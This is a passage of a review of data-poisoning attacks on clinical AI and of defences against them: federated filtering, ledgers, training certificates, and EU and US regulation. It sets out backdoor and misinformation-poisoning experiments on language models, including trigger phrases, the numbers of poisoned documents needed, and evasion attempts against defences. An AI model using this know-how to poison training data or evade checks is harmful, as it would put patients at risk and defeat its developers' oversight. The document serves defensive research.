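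*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a breast cancer case study from 2024, describes the models that clinical researchers were already using. BioBERT and BioMegatron were trained on biomedical articles, and MedBERT and GatorTron on health records without patients' names. Researchers share such models because training one is expensive, so a single poisoned model could affect projects at many hospitals. According to the study, most language models depend on web pages and other public text, which outsiders can alter. Poisoning a model trained on health records would normally require an insider.

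### One million false tokens in 100 billion

Alber, Yang and colleagues at New York University tested the effect of false medical text in pretraining and published the results in Nature Medicine in January 2025. They used the Pile, a public text collection that developers often use for training. TechSpot reports that they chose 60 topics, 20 each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5% of the Pile's documents mentioned these topics.

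The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write the false articles. They then trained models on copies of the Pile in which false text replaced 0.5% or 1% of the material on one of the three fields. These models produced more false information about the targeted topics and more harmful content about other medical subjects.

The researchers then tried smaller amounts. When they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with vaccine misinformation, harmful content rose by 4.8%, as Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*. The 2,000 articles needed for this cost US$5 to generate.

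The rise is hard to interpret without the rate for a clean model, which neither news article gives. If 10% of a clean model's answers were harmful, a relative rise of 4.8% would raise the rate to about 10.5%, but a rise of 4.8 percentage points would raise it to 14.8%. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained incorrect information at this level of poisoning, again without a figure for comparison.

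The 0.001% figure also makes the attack look smaller than it was, because most of the Pile has nothing to do with vaccines. On average, each of the 60 topics accounted for 0.075% of the documents. If vaccines had a similar share of the text, about 1.3% of the text on vaccines was false.

The poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the researchers tried. A model can answer a benchmark's fixed list of questions correctly and still give harmful advice on other questions. Doctors might not notice the difference either, because clean models also make things up. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which GPT-4, now an old model, invented details in 42% of its summaries of 100 emergency visits.

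Changing the prompts and fine-tuning the models on instructions did not repair the damage.

An outsider could try to get false articles into training data by posting them online before a developer collects web pages. NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, describes how a web page could hide a made-up study claiming that surgeons can safely open the skull without anaesthesia. But the researchers altered their own copies of the Pile, so their experiment doesn't show how many such pages would get past a developer's filters.

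### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The researchers also built a check for false medical claims. It uses a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the validated relationships between them, such as "metformin treats type 2 diabetes". The check works as follows:

1. The language model writes an answer.
2. Software finds the medical terms in the answer and the phrases that connect them.
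3. It looks for each of these relationships in the knowledge graph.
4. It flags phrases that the graph does not support, such as "metformin cures breast cancer".

Three measures describe how well such a check works. Recall is the share of harmful passages that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really are harmful. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

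*From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) reports a recall of 91.9% and an F1 score of 85.7% for the check, which implies a precision of about 80%. For every 100 harmful passages, the check would catch about 92, miss about 8, and wrongly flag about 23 harmless ones.

Precision would be lower in a hospital where harmful passages are rare. If half of the test passages were harmful, the 23 false alarms came from 100 harmless passages. At the same error rates, if only 100 of 10,000 passages in daily use were harmful, the check would catch about 92 of them but also flag more than 2,200 harmless ones, so only about 4% of its warnings would be right.

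The check can also flag a true statement that is too new to be in the graph. Abbreviations are another likely source of error. Artsi and colleagues point out that "OD" means "once daily" in Britain but "right eye" in North America. The check may also miss an answer that leaves out an urgent warning if the answer contains no false phrase.

The check runs almost in real time on ordinary computers, and it works with any language model because it uses only the model's answers. It does not clean the training data or repair the model, so a hospital that used the same model without the check would still get the false answers.

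### Poisoned examples at every participant

*ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, March 2026) presents a defence that works on the training data itself. The paper covers federated instruction tuning, in which several organisations fine-tune a shared language model on their own questions and answers. In its scenario, the organisations are honest but collect some of their examples from outsiders, who have planted a backdoor in them. In a hospital, these examples might come from patients' messages.

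Robust aggregation does poorly here because no participant stands out. In the main tests, each of the 25 participants had data that was 10% poisoned, so every update moved the model towards the backdoor. On one dataset, the simplest attack succeeded 98.1% of the time with plain averaging, 97.3% with the median and 96.8% with Krum.

ProtegoFed looks for the poisoned samples before training starts. It uses each sample's gradient, the change to the model that this sample alone would call for:

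1. Each participant calculates the gradient of every sample for one small part of the model. It converts the gradients into frequencies, much as audio software splits a sound into low and high notes, and groups similar samples.
2. It sends the server the average of its largest group, but no individual samples.
3. The server groups these averages and calculates the centre of the largest group.
4. Each participant adds this centre to its own data as an extra point and groups the samples again. It trains only on the samples that fall into the same group as the centre.

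The method relies on a backdoor being a simpler pattern than those in clean data, because it links many different questions to one answer rather than to many. According to Zhao and colleagues, simple patterns show up more strongly at low frequencies.

The exchange with the server is necessary because each participant has little data, usually 200 samples, 20 of them poisoned. The exchange also helps a participant whose data are mostly poisoned. Without it, that participant would mistake the poisoned group for the clean one.

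The tests of ProtegoFed covered four attacks on four collections of general questions and answers, none of them clinical. ProtegoFed found every poisoned sample in 14 of the 16 combinations, and 92.0% and 99.4% in the other two. The attacks succeeded between 21% and 99.9% of the time without a defence, and never succeeded with ProtegoFed. When the data contained no poisoned samples, ProtegoFed lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

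The detection method removed more clean samples when the share of poison varied widely between participants. On one dataset, recall was 98.3% and F1 was 67.9%, which implies that about half of the removed samples were clean. The model's accuracy on general questions barely fell, but a hospital would need to know whether the clean samples removed described patients with rare diseases.

The method fails if poisoned samples outnumber clean ones everywhere. It also can't make a dishonest participant clean its data. When 40% of the participants were dishonest, the honest ones still found 99.5% of their own poisoned samples, but the backdoor worked 40.3% of the time in the shared model. Adding a filter for suspicious updates at the server reduced that rate to zero.

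Zhao and colleagues also tried to evade their own defence, ProtegoFed, by linking one trigger to four different answers. ProtegoFed then detected only 62% of the poisoned samples. But the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time even without a defence, so it was not a useful way around ProtegoFed.

False articles like those in the vaccine test may be harder for ProtegoFed to find. They have no trigger and make many different claims, so their gradients may not form a separate group. Zhao and colleagues did not test this kind of text.

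### 250 documents across model sizes

Researchers usually measure poisoning as a share of the training data, such as the 0.001% in the vaccine test. The study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that the number of poisoned samples is a better measure for some attacks.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models generally trained on more text. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training text, which taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

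The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share more than 20 times smaller.

The researchers also gave a partly trained model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned data between 0.1% and 5%, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had been trained on.

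Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the ordinary training data from 1,000 to 100,000 samples barely changed the number of poisoned samples the attack needed.

These results cover a few simple behaviours, each activated by a trigger. The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives later safety training. They also did not test label flipping or clinical data.

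### The evidence for 100 to 500 samples in healthcare

In their review, Abtahi and colleagues apply this idea to healthcare AI in general and estimate that an attack needs 100 to 500 poisoned samples. The table summarises their main evidence.

| Model and healthcare use | Poisoned samples | Attack success | What the tests used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, clinical notes and diagnosis | 250–500 | 60–80% | Standard language datasets |
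| Language model, decision support | 100–250 | 60–75% | Artificial feedback |
| Convolutional network, radiology and pathology | 100–500 | 70–95% | Everyday images, some medical images |
| Vision transformer, medical imaging | 200–400 | 65–85% | General image benchmarks |
| Federated language model, several institutions | 250 | At least 60% | Simulated federation |
| Scheduling agent, hospital workflow | 150–300 | 65–80% | Simulated environments |

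The reviewers mostly extrapolated the healthcare uses from the results. Only the row on convolutional networks, a common type of image model, mentions medical data, and it doesn't give separate figures for that data. The other rows describe general benchmarks or simulations. This evidence makes an attack on a clinical model plausible, but it doesn't establish how many samples an attacker would need.

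Some of the citations are also doubtful. The review cites a 2018 paper for vision transformers, two years before researchers introduced them. It cites the same 2023 paper for federated language models as for clinical notes. Souly and colleagues say that paper reports an attack on a language model called T5, in which 100 samples were enough to make chosen phrases seem negative, and they don't mention federated training. The review lists further studies in an appendix, so these problems don't disprove its claim.

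The lower end of the range conflicts with the pretraining result, where 100 documents were too few. The number needed probably depends on the task, the trigger and the stage of training.

### Why repetition is not the explanation

Abtahi and colleagues attribute the pattern to repetition. Developers often train a model on the same data three to five times, so 250 poisoned samples give it 750 to 1,250 exposures to the backdoor.

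Training for three to five passes repeats the clean samples as often as the poisoned ones, so the poisoned share stays the same. If 250 of a million samples are poisoned, the share is 0.025% after both one pass and five. Souly and colleagues used only one pass in their fine-tuning experiments, and the number of poisoned samples still mattered far more than their share.

A better explanation is that clean data contain no evidence against the backdoor. In the earlier example of a marked brain scan, clean scans did not change w, the weight the model gave to the mark.

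Suppose there are N samples, m of them poisoned, and the software trains on batches of B samples. After each batch, it changes w by the learning rate η times the average push from the samples in that batch. Each poisoned sample pushes w by g and each clean sample by 0. One pass has N/B batches, and on average a share m/N of each batch is poisoned, so the total change is

(N/B) × η × (m/N) × g = ηmg/B

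The size of the dataset does not change how many poisoned samples a model trains on in one pass. With 250 poisoned samples and batches of 100, a dataset of 10,000 gives 100 batches with an average of 2.5 poisoned samples each, while a dataset of a million gives 10,000 batches with an average of 0.025 each. The total is 250 in both cases. Five passes would multiply this total by five, so repetition can strengthen a backdoor, but only because the clean samples do not counteract it.

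In a real network, the push from poisoned examples shrinks as the model learns the trigger. The same parameters also serve many purposes, so training on clean data can disturb a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the English-to-German backdoor slowly weakened.

Federated averaging dilutes a malicious site's change to w because the honest sites leave w unchanged. With four sites of equal size, a quarter of the change remains after each round, which may be why a single malicious site had limited success in Coduri's brain scan experiment.

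### Why label flipping is different

Label flipping usually has no trigger, so correctly labelled samples counteract it, and the same number of false labels does much less harm in a larger dataset. If someone changes the labels of 250 images of a certain cancer from "malignant" to "benign", half of that cancer's labels are wrong in a dataset with 500 images of it, but only 0.5% are wrong in a dataset with 50,000. A model that can't distinguish the altered images from the others would learn to give this cancer about a 50% chance of being malignant from the smaller dataset and 99.5% from the larger one.

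The harm from false labels depends on their share of similar cases rather than of the whole dataset. In a collection of a million images, 250 false labels are only 0.025%, but they would ruin the model's answers about a cancer that appears in only 500 images if they were all on those images.

The fine-tuning experiment by Souly and colleagues did not test whether more correct refusals of harmful requests would have weakened the attack. The number of these refusals always equalled the number of poisoned samples. The extra clean data consisted of ordinary, harmless requests, which do not show a model how to answer a harmful one.

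The false vaccine articles are closer to label flipping than to a backdoor, because accurate text about vaccines contradicts them. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on LLaMA 2, a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need 40,000 articles and cost less than US$100. That is 20 times as many articles for 20 times as much text, so they assumed that the attack's success depends on the false articles' share of the training data. They did not train such a model to check. Even if the number of articles needed does grow with the training data, the cost of writing them would hardly deter an attacker.

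## Proving where training data came from and that it was not changed

Filters and robust aggregation look for unusual data or updates. Cryptographic tools can show which hospital supplied a file, whether anyone has changed it since, and whether a developer trained on it. They work even when the file looks normal, so they can expose changes that no filter would detect, but they can't show whether the diagnosis in the file is right.

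### One mislabelled X-ray and four tools

Consider again the lung cancer X-ray with the label "normal".

A hash of an image file changes if someone edits even a single pixel. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. Hospitals often keep labels in a separate table, so the hash must cover the label as well as the image, or edits to that table will go undetected. If someone changes a "cancer" label after the hospital calculates this combined hash, a new hash of the data won't match the original, but this check can't detect a label that was already wrong when the hospital calculated the first hash.

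An attacker who can replace the file may be able to replace its hash too. To prevent this, the hospital can digitally sign the hash with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the hospital's private key signed this exact file. However, an employee with access to the key can also sign a file that contains a false label.

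In a shared ledger, such as a blockchain, several parties each keep a copy of the same list of records. Each entry includes a hash of the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. If the hospital enters the X-ray's signed hash in March and swaps the label in June, the other parties can tell that the file has changed. They cannot tell from the ledger whether the March label was correct.

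A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that lets one party show that it did a calculation correctly, or that a hidden number meets a condition, without revealing the data. A developer could use one to prove that a model's training set consisted of exactly the files that the hospitals signed. The proof would still be valid if one of those files were a mislabelled X-ray, because it does not check whether the labels are correct.

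### A key file for every data file

Jodayree (2023), in *Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, proposed a way for a server to check files that stay at the sites:

1. Before a site collects data, the server sends it a password and a public encryption key. The site can encrypt files with this key, but only the server should be able to decrypt them.
2. Whenever the site creates a data file, its software also creates a key file. The key file contains the password, a checksum of the data file, and the positions and values of 75 randomly chosen bytes.
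3. The software encrypts the key file.
4. Before training, the site sends the server the key file and the data file's current checksum. The server decrypts the key file and compares the password, the checksum and the sampled bytes.
5. If anything differs, the server removes the site from training.

Jodayree tested the method on a sample text file. The software accepted the original in all 100 runs and also detected a modified version. The test involved no clinical data or model training, so it doesn't show how much poisoning the method would prevent.

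The thesis puts an attacker's chance of escaping detection at 0.78%. This assumes a file of 100 characters, 50 of them in the key file, and an attacker who changes seven characters without altering the checksum. Each change then has a 50% chance of missing the sampled characters, so the chance that all seven miss is 0.5⁷, or 0.78%. A real X-ray file is far larger. If it has 10 million bytes and a backdoor trigger changes 1% of them, a sample of 75 random bytes would miss the trigger entirely about 47% of the time, and would almost certainly miss a changed label.

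Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the checksum. The thesis describes it in one place as a hash and in another as a check on the file's size. A size check would not detect a label changed from "cancer" to "normal", because both words have six letters.

The site also keeps the key file until training begins. An insider with the password could change the label and make a new key file. The server could prevent this by collecting each key file as soon as the site makes it.

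The extra traffic is modest. Jodayree's formula for the worst-case traffic is 3 × N × δ × y, for N sites with δ files each and key files of length y. Ten sites with 10,000 files each and key files of 400 bytes would exchange about 120 megabytes. Jodayree did not measure the extra computing time.

The server has to trust each site until the key file exists. If an X-ray was mislabelled before then, the wrong label will still pass a check against the key file.

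### A ledger of every site's models

In the system described by Kuo and Pham (2022), in *Detecting model misconducts in decentralized healthcare federated learning*, hospitals exchange models through a shared ledger instead of a central server. Every site can read all the earlier models, and it runs three checks on each new one:

- The auditing check looks for an exact copy of an earlier model, or a model that is empty.
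- The coefficient check combines the new model with the previous shared model and looks for a sudden change of direction compared with earlier rounds.
- The performance check tests the result on the site's own patients and looks for an unusual AUC.

A model that fails any one of them counts as misconduct.

The tests used logistic regression and three sets of patient records, which the researchers divided at random among four simulated sites. The records covered 1,253 patients with a possible heart attack, 141 with a possible cancer, and 157,493 with a possible *Clostridioides difficile* infection. The researchers tampered with each model with a probability of 25%, in one of ten ways. These included copying another site's model, sending random numbers, reversing the model, and adding noise to it.

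With all ten kinds of tampering mixed together, the software caught 94% to 98% of the false models. But only 27% to 30% of the models it flagged were false, compared with 25% if it had flagged every model. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged 75% to 89% of the honest models.

Kuo and Pham report much better results for identifying which sites had ever tampered, including perfect precision on the infection data. This is probably because of how they set up the test. Training on those data took about 30 rounds per run, and a site with a 25% chance of tampering in each round has about one chance in 5,600 of never tampering. Practically every site had therefore tampered at least once, so software that flagged all of them would also have had perfect precision.

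The checks are fast, at under a millisecond per round. The ledger's clearest benefit is that all sites have the same history, so any of them can spot a copied model. Although the sites do not have to trust a central server, they still have to trust one another's data. Kuo and Pham explicitly assume that the data are trustworthy and only the models may be false. A hospital that trains normally on the mislabelled X-ray sends a genuine model, which the system is not meant to catch.

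### What the ledger adds in FedSecure-Chain

Alruwaili and Moulahi (2026), in *A robust and verifiable federated learning framework for preventing data poisonous threats*, combine a filter, robust aggregation and a ledger. In their system, FedSecure-Chain, a central server does the following in each round:

1. It compares every site's update with the others, for example by measuring the angle between the update and the average. Updates that are more than two standard deviations less similar than usual are suspicious.
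2. It excludes suspicious updates or reduces their weight.
3. It combines the rest with a robust rule such as Krum or the median.
4. It calculates a SHA-256 hash of each update together with the round number and the site's identity. It then hashes these in pairs, and the results in pairs again, until a single hash remains.
5. It writes this final hash to Ethereum, a public blockchain, and records a trust score for each site on a private ledger. A site's score falls by 0.1 for a suspicious update and rises by 0.05 for a normal one.

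The data were 569 records of breast tumour samples, each with 30 measurements. The researchers divided 397 of them unevenly among ten simulated sites and kept 86 for testing. Two of the ten sites were malicious. Without an attack, accuracy was 94.2%.

| Attack | Defence | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | Angle filter and Krum | 82% | 92.8% |
| Falsified updates | Spectral filter and Krum | 75% | 91.3% |
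| Backdoor | Angle filter and median | 84% | 93.1% |

All the gain in accuracy comes from the filter and the aggregation rule. The ledger records the updates but doesn't change them, so removing it would leave these figures the same. The server could keep the trust scores in an ordinary database. The results don't show how much the filter and the aggregation rule each contribute, because the researchers report results only for the two combined.

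The results are also weak evidence. With 86 test records, one error changes accuracy by more than a percentage point. The paper describes its attack success rates as "adjusted to scientifically realistic values" and its detection scores as "expected", so neither set of figures should count as a measurement.

The ledger makes it possible to find out later whether someone altered, deleted or replaced an update. A hospital can recalculate the hash of the update it sent and use it with about four other hashes to check that the update is included in the final hash on Ethereum. This check can reveal tampering that happens after the server has written the entry. Even in the researchers' own test, an audit found a few missing entries and mismatched hashes.

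The hospitals still have to trust the server. It has access to every update, selects which ones to exclude, and is the only party allowed to write to the ledger. If it logs a false hash, the affected hospital will notice only if it checks the hash. The ledger doesn't contain the updates themselves, so the hospitals can't use it to recalculate the shared model and confirm that the server combined the updates correctly.

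The cost is small, though the paper gives conflicting figures of $0.05 and $1.51 per round. The $1.51 figure comes from spreading the cost of four entries, the equivalent of $15.11, over ten rounds. The design requires one entry in every round, which would cost about $3.78 per round at the same prices.

### Checking one another without a central server

PoCQ, a June 2026 design, removes the server that FedSecure-Chain relies on. Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026), in *PoCQ*, have the sites check one another:

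1. Each site trains the model and publishes a signed hash of its update, along with the size of the change in each of the model's four layers.
2. Once all the hashes are public, each site sends its update to four to six other sites. The previous ledger entry determines which ones, so nobody can choose a friendly checker.
3. Each checker compares the update with the median of the others it holds. It rejects the update if at least two layers have changed by more than 2.5 times the median or less than a tenth of it, or if the update points in the opposite direction.
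4. The checker publishes its vote and the numbers behind it.
5. The sites average the accepted updates, giving more weight to sites with a good record.

Publishing the hashes first prevents a site from waiting for the others' updates and then designing its own to match. It also exposes a site that submits an exact copy of another's update, because the two hashes are the same.

The penalties depend on the strength of the evidence. The network permanently removes a site that votes against its own published numbers, because this proves that the site broke the rules. A site with unusual updates may just have unusual patients, so the network suspends it instead, at first for five rounds.

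The tests used small images of bowel tissue and 20 simulated sites with different mixes of tissue. Four of the sites were malicious. Without an attack, PoCQ and plain averaging both reached about 77.6% accuracy.

| Attack | False updates excluded | Honest updates excluded | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, PoCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 93.0% | 0.3% | 74.7% | 76.8% |
| Reversed updates | 91.0% | 0% | 67.9% | 77.2% |
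| Fang | 7.5% | 4.6% | 76.8% | 76.4% |
| Min-Max | 5.0% | 0.7% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| LIE | 0% | 0.1% | 77.0% | 76.7% |

The last three attacks use updates designed to resemble honest ones, and PoCQ missed almost all of these updates. They did little damage here, even though the researchers let the attackers see every honest update, which the design would not normally allow. The damage could be greater with more malicious sites.

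PoCQ made each round take about 8% longer. It doesn't require trust in a central party, but it depends on most sites being honest. Accuracy was still 77.6% when eight of the 20 sites reversed their updates, but fell to 13.2% when ten did. With ten, the attackers shifted the median, which led the network to exclude 96% of the honest updates.

Removing sites proven to have cheated can increase the share of poisoners among those that remain. In one test, six sites cast false votes and four others sent poisoned updates. The network correctly removed the six but also suspended four honest sites, so the poisoners made up four of the remaining ten. Accuracy fell to 67.7%.

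Abed and colleagues did not test label flipping. A hospital that trains normally on the mislabelled X-ray would publish a correct hash and correct layer sizes, and its update would probably look ordinary to the checkers.

### Proving which data a model learned from

Even if every file has a valid signature, a developer could secretly train on something else. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, published in September, describe a way to check this without repeating the whole training run:

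1. Before each training step, a program running alongside the training software records hashes of the data and a compact fingerprint of the model.
2. After the step, it records a fingerprint of the changed model. It signs each record and links it to the one before.
3. It then decides at random whether to check the step, with a probability of 1%.
4. If so, it repeats the step with the declared data and compares the results.

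The developer has to commit to the result before learning whether the program will check it. If a repeated step always exposes undeclared data, the chance that k false steps all escape is

(1 − 0.01)ᵏ

A single false step goes undetected 99% of the time. The chance that all false steps go undetected falls to about 37% when there are 100 of them and to less than 1% when there are 500. The method is therefore good at detecting sustained poisoning but is likely to miss a single undeclared X-ray.

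In tests, the method almost always detected added, removed or substituted data when the amounts were at least as large as those in published poisoning attacks. For a model with about 2 billion parameters, it made training take up to 1.19 times as long and use up to 1.11 times as much memory.

A full zero-knowledge proof of training would need less trust but much more computing. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, and their largest model was 200 times that size. Their faster version relies on the recording program, which runs on the developer's own computers, so anyone who uses the certificate has to trust that the developer could not alter or imitate the program.

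All the tests used language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. None used clinical data, medical images or a network of hospitals.

The method could still help with the mislabelled X-ray after someone finds the mistake. If the developer discloses the training data, the certificate can show whether a particular sample was used in training, so a hospital could find out which models had learned from the wrong label. Before the mistake is found, the certificate would only confirm that the developer had trained on the X-ray as declared, with the label "normal".

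### When the server can't see the updates

Keeping data at the hospitals does not fully protect patients' privacy, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from an update, as Jodayree's thesis notes. Secure aggregation addresses this by hiding each update from the server. In a common version, every pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts:

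| Hospital | True update | Random numbers | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | +40, +15 | 56.0 |
| B | 1.1 | −40, +22 | −16.9 |
| C | −8.0 | −15, −22 | −45.0 |
| Total | −5.9 | 0 | −5.9 |

The random numbers cancel out, so the server gets the correct total. Real systems draw them from such a large range that the numbers a hospital sends reveal nothing about its true update.

The server also can't tell that hospital C's value was −8. It can calculate the average, −1.97, but can't take a median or find an outlier. It could record a hash of what C sent, but this would only prove that C sent −45.

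Three of the systems above conflict with secure aggregation for this reason. Kuo and Pham's system shows every model to every site, FedSecure-Chain's server reads all the updates, and PoCQ reveals each update to several other hospitals. Checks on the data files, such as Jodayree's key files, don't need the updates, so they could run alongside secure aggregation.

### Proving the size of a hidden update

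A zero-knowledge proof can restore one check without revealing the update. The usual measure of an update's size is its norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the parameters. The check works as follows:

1. The hospital sends a commitment to its update. Like a sealed envelope, a commitment hides its contents but prevents the hospital from changing them later.
2. It sends a proof that the norm of the committed update is no greater than a limit set in advance.
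3. It also proves that the disguised numbers it sends for secure aggregation contain the same update. Otherwise it could prove the size of a harmless update and send a different one.
4. The server adds up only the updates with valid proofs.

With a limit of 1.5, hospital C could not produce a valid proof for −8, so the server would exclude C. The random numbers that A and B shared with C would then not cancel out, and the total would be 39.1 instead of 2.1. A and B would have to help the server remove those random numbers.

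The server can't shrink an oversized update that it can't read. An honest hospital whose unusual patients produce a large update must therefore shrink it before sending, or be excluded from that round.

A size limit also doesn't restrict an update's direction. If C reversed an honest update of 1.0, it would send −1.0, which has the same size and passes. In the PoCQ tests, the accuracy of plain averaging fell by almost ten percentage points when four of the 20 sites reversed their updates. Checkers' size tests flagged these updates an average of only 0.36 times per round, while their direction tests flagged them 6.20 times.

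A proof about an update's direction would need an honest update for comparison, and even that might not be enough. In the same tests, the LIE updates were closer to the typical direction than the honest ones, with an average cosine similarity of 0.69 compared with 0.23. The hospital with the mislabelled X-ray could pass either check without disguising anything.

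## What the law requires of data checks and what privacy law restricts

Cryptography can show which hospital signed a file, but not that anyone checked the diagnosis in it. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes the provider, the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, responsible for that check. The Act is in force, but its rules on training data will not apply to medical devices until August 2028, and the EU may replace them before then.

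### What Articles 10 and 15 require

Article 10 covers the quality of the data used to train, validate and test a "high-risk" system. The provider must address where the data came from, why any personal data was originally collected, how the data was labelled and cleaned, and what gaps or biases remain. The data must be relevant, representative enough for the intended use and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The COVID-19 studies that compared adult patients with small children would have failed this test even if every label had been correct.

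The Act sets no acceptable error rate and does not require a second radiologist to reread the labels. How much checking is feasible also depends on the size of the dataset, since a company can reread 500 scans far more easily than 500,000. The provider has to describe its labelling and cleaning methods in the technical documentation, and the Act gives outlier detection as an example of a cleaning method. It does not require anyone to delete the outliers, which can include scans from patients with rare diseases.

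Article 15 covers security and names data poisoning. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pretrained components. Abtahi and colleagues write that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing, in which a developer attacks its own system to test the defences. Article 15 indeed prescribes no particular test, but a provider with no defence against poisoning would struggle to show that it complied.

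Article 15 is less clear about insiders. It begins with attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit a system's weaknesses, but a technician who falsifies labels may be authorised to use the archive. The sentence on poisoning doesn't repeat that limit, so it probably covers insiders too. A labelling mistake is not an attack and falls under Article 10 alone. Since a provider often can't tell a mistake from an attack, it needs much the same label checks for both.

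### Which clinical models the Act covers

A medical AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and device law requires an outside body to assess it. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment generally needs such an assessment, so a product that checks X-rays for cancer is covered. Software in the lowest-risk device class is not covered, and nor are models built solely for research, which would include those of many academic federations. A hospital that builds a model for its own patients can sometimes use it without an outside assessment, in which case the model also seems to be exempt from these duties.

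The duties were due to start for devices on 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties start earlier, on 2 December 2027, for systems on a separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emergency patient triage.

Older devices get a further exemption. If a company sells the first unit of a device in July 2028, it can keep selling identical units without meeting Article 10 until it significantly changes the design. The amendment doesn't specify whether retraining on new data is such a change, so it is unclear how the exemption applies to models that hospitals update regularly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

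The European Parliament and Council told the European Commission to specify, by 2 August 2027, where device law already gives equal or better protection than the AI Act, so that the matching duties in the Act can be limited. The duties it may limit include those in Articles 10 and 15.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a separate reform that could go much further. It would revise the device regulations to reduce the burden on manufacturers (European Parliament, 2025) and move medical devices to another part of the AI Act's list of product laws. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*, the high-risk requirements would then apply to devices only if a further Commission act required it.

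The July 2026 amendment did not fold the AI requirements into device law. Parliament had wanted to do so, but the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both sets of rules, according to the *AI Digital Health Newsletter* from MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that on 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee voted 28 to 3, with 6 abstentions, to remove overlapping requirements for AI devices and have the Commission write tailored ones. The full Parliament expects to vote between 14 and 17 December, and negotiations with the Council would follow.

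Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected to an earlier version of the plan in March, arguing that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose the meaningful duties. On the day of the committee vote, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members have a commercial interest in inspections, but the concern is reasonable for training data, because the current device regulation requires sound software development and information security and has no equivalent of Article 10. If this version of the reform passes, the duty to check labels will depend on rules that the Commission has not yet written.

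### Device guidance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives most of its detailed advice on training data in guidance, which does not bind manufacturers even when final. A company may take another approach that satisfies the underlying law, but an FDA reviewer can still ask for information the company left out.

The most relevant document is *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, which the FDA issued as a draft in January 2025. It recommends that a manufacturer describe:

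- the sites that supplied the data, how they collected it, and how well it represents the intended patients
- how the manufacturer established the correct answer for each case, and how uncertain that answer is
- who labelled the data, with what qualifications and instructions, and how they settled disagreements
- how the manufacturer kept test data separate from training data, for instance by taking them from different sites

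This is more specific about labels than Article 10. The draft also lists data poisoning among the threats to AI devices, so Abtahi and colleagues are only partly fair when they complain that FDA policy concentrates on declining performance rather than attacks. They are right that the draft does not require a poisoning test.

The FDA's general guidance on device cybersecurity, reissued in final form in June 2025, recommends that manufacturers analyse threats and test their security controls. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the binding law behind this guidance, requires makers of devices that can connect to the internet to plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and to provide reasonable assurance that the devices are secure. The section does not mention training data. Separate quality rules require manufacturers to control what they buy from suppliers, which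 gives the FDA some authority over a company that accepts medical data without checking it.

### Quality labels and security advice

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025, will give researchers and companies access to health data through national bodies. Most of its rules on this access apply from March 2029. Users will work on the data in a secure computing environment and export only results that do not identify anyone, so a developer could inspect training samples without receiving a copy.

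A dataset can carry a quality label that covers its documentation, accuracy, completeness, checks for bias and later changes. The label is compulsory for data collected with public funding and voluntary otherwise. The organisation that holds the data applies the label itself, and a national body can investigate a label it doubts and revoke it. The label does not set a maximum share of wrong diagnoses, so a developer would still have to check a sample of the data.

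Abtahi and colleagues suggest adding a check for attacks to the label's examination of bias. They also warn that three to five compromised countries out of 27 could poison shared models through federated learning. That might happen in a project that uses federated learning, but the regulation doesn't require it. A developer working in a secure environment would also have a better chance of finding bad samples than a federated server has.

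In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published *AI Data Security*, which gives advice for organisations of every kind. It recommends recording where data came from, using hashes and digital signatures, looking for anomalies before training, and asking suppliers to certify that their data contains no known malicious material. A hospital could put most of this into a contract, but a supplier may certify data in good faith without knowing that some labels are wrong.

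### Whether privacy law prevents the checks

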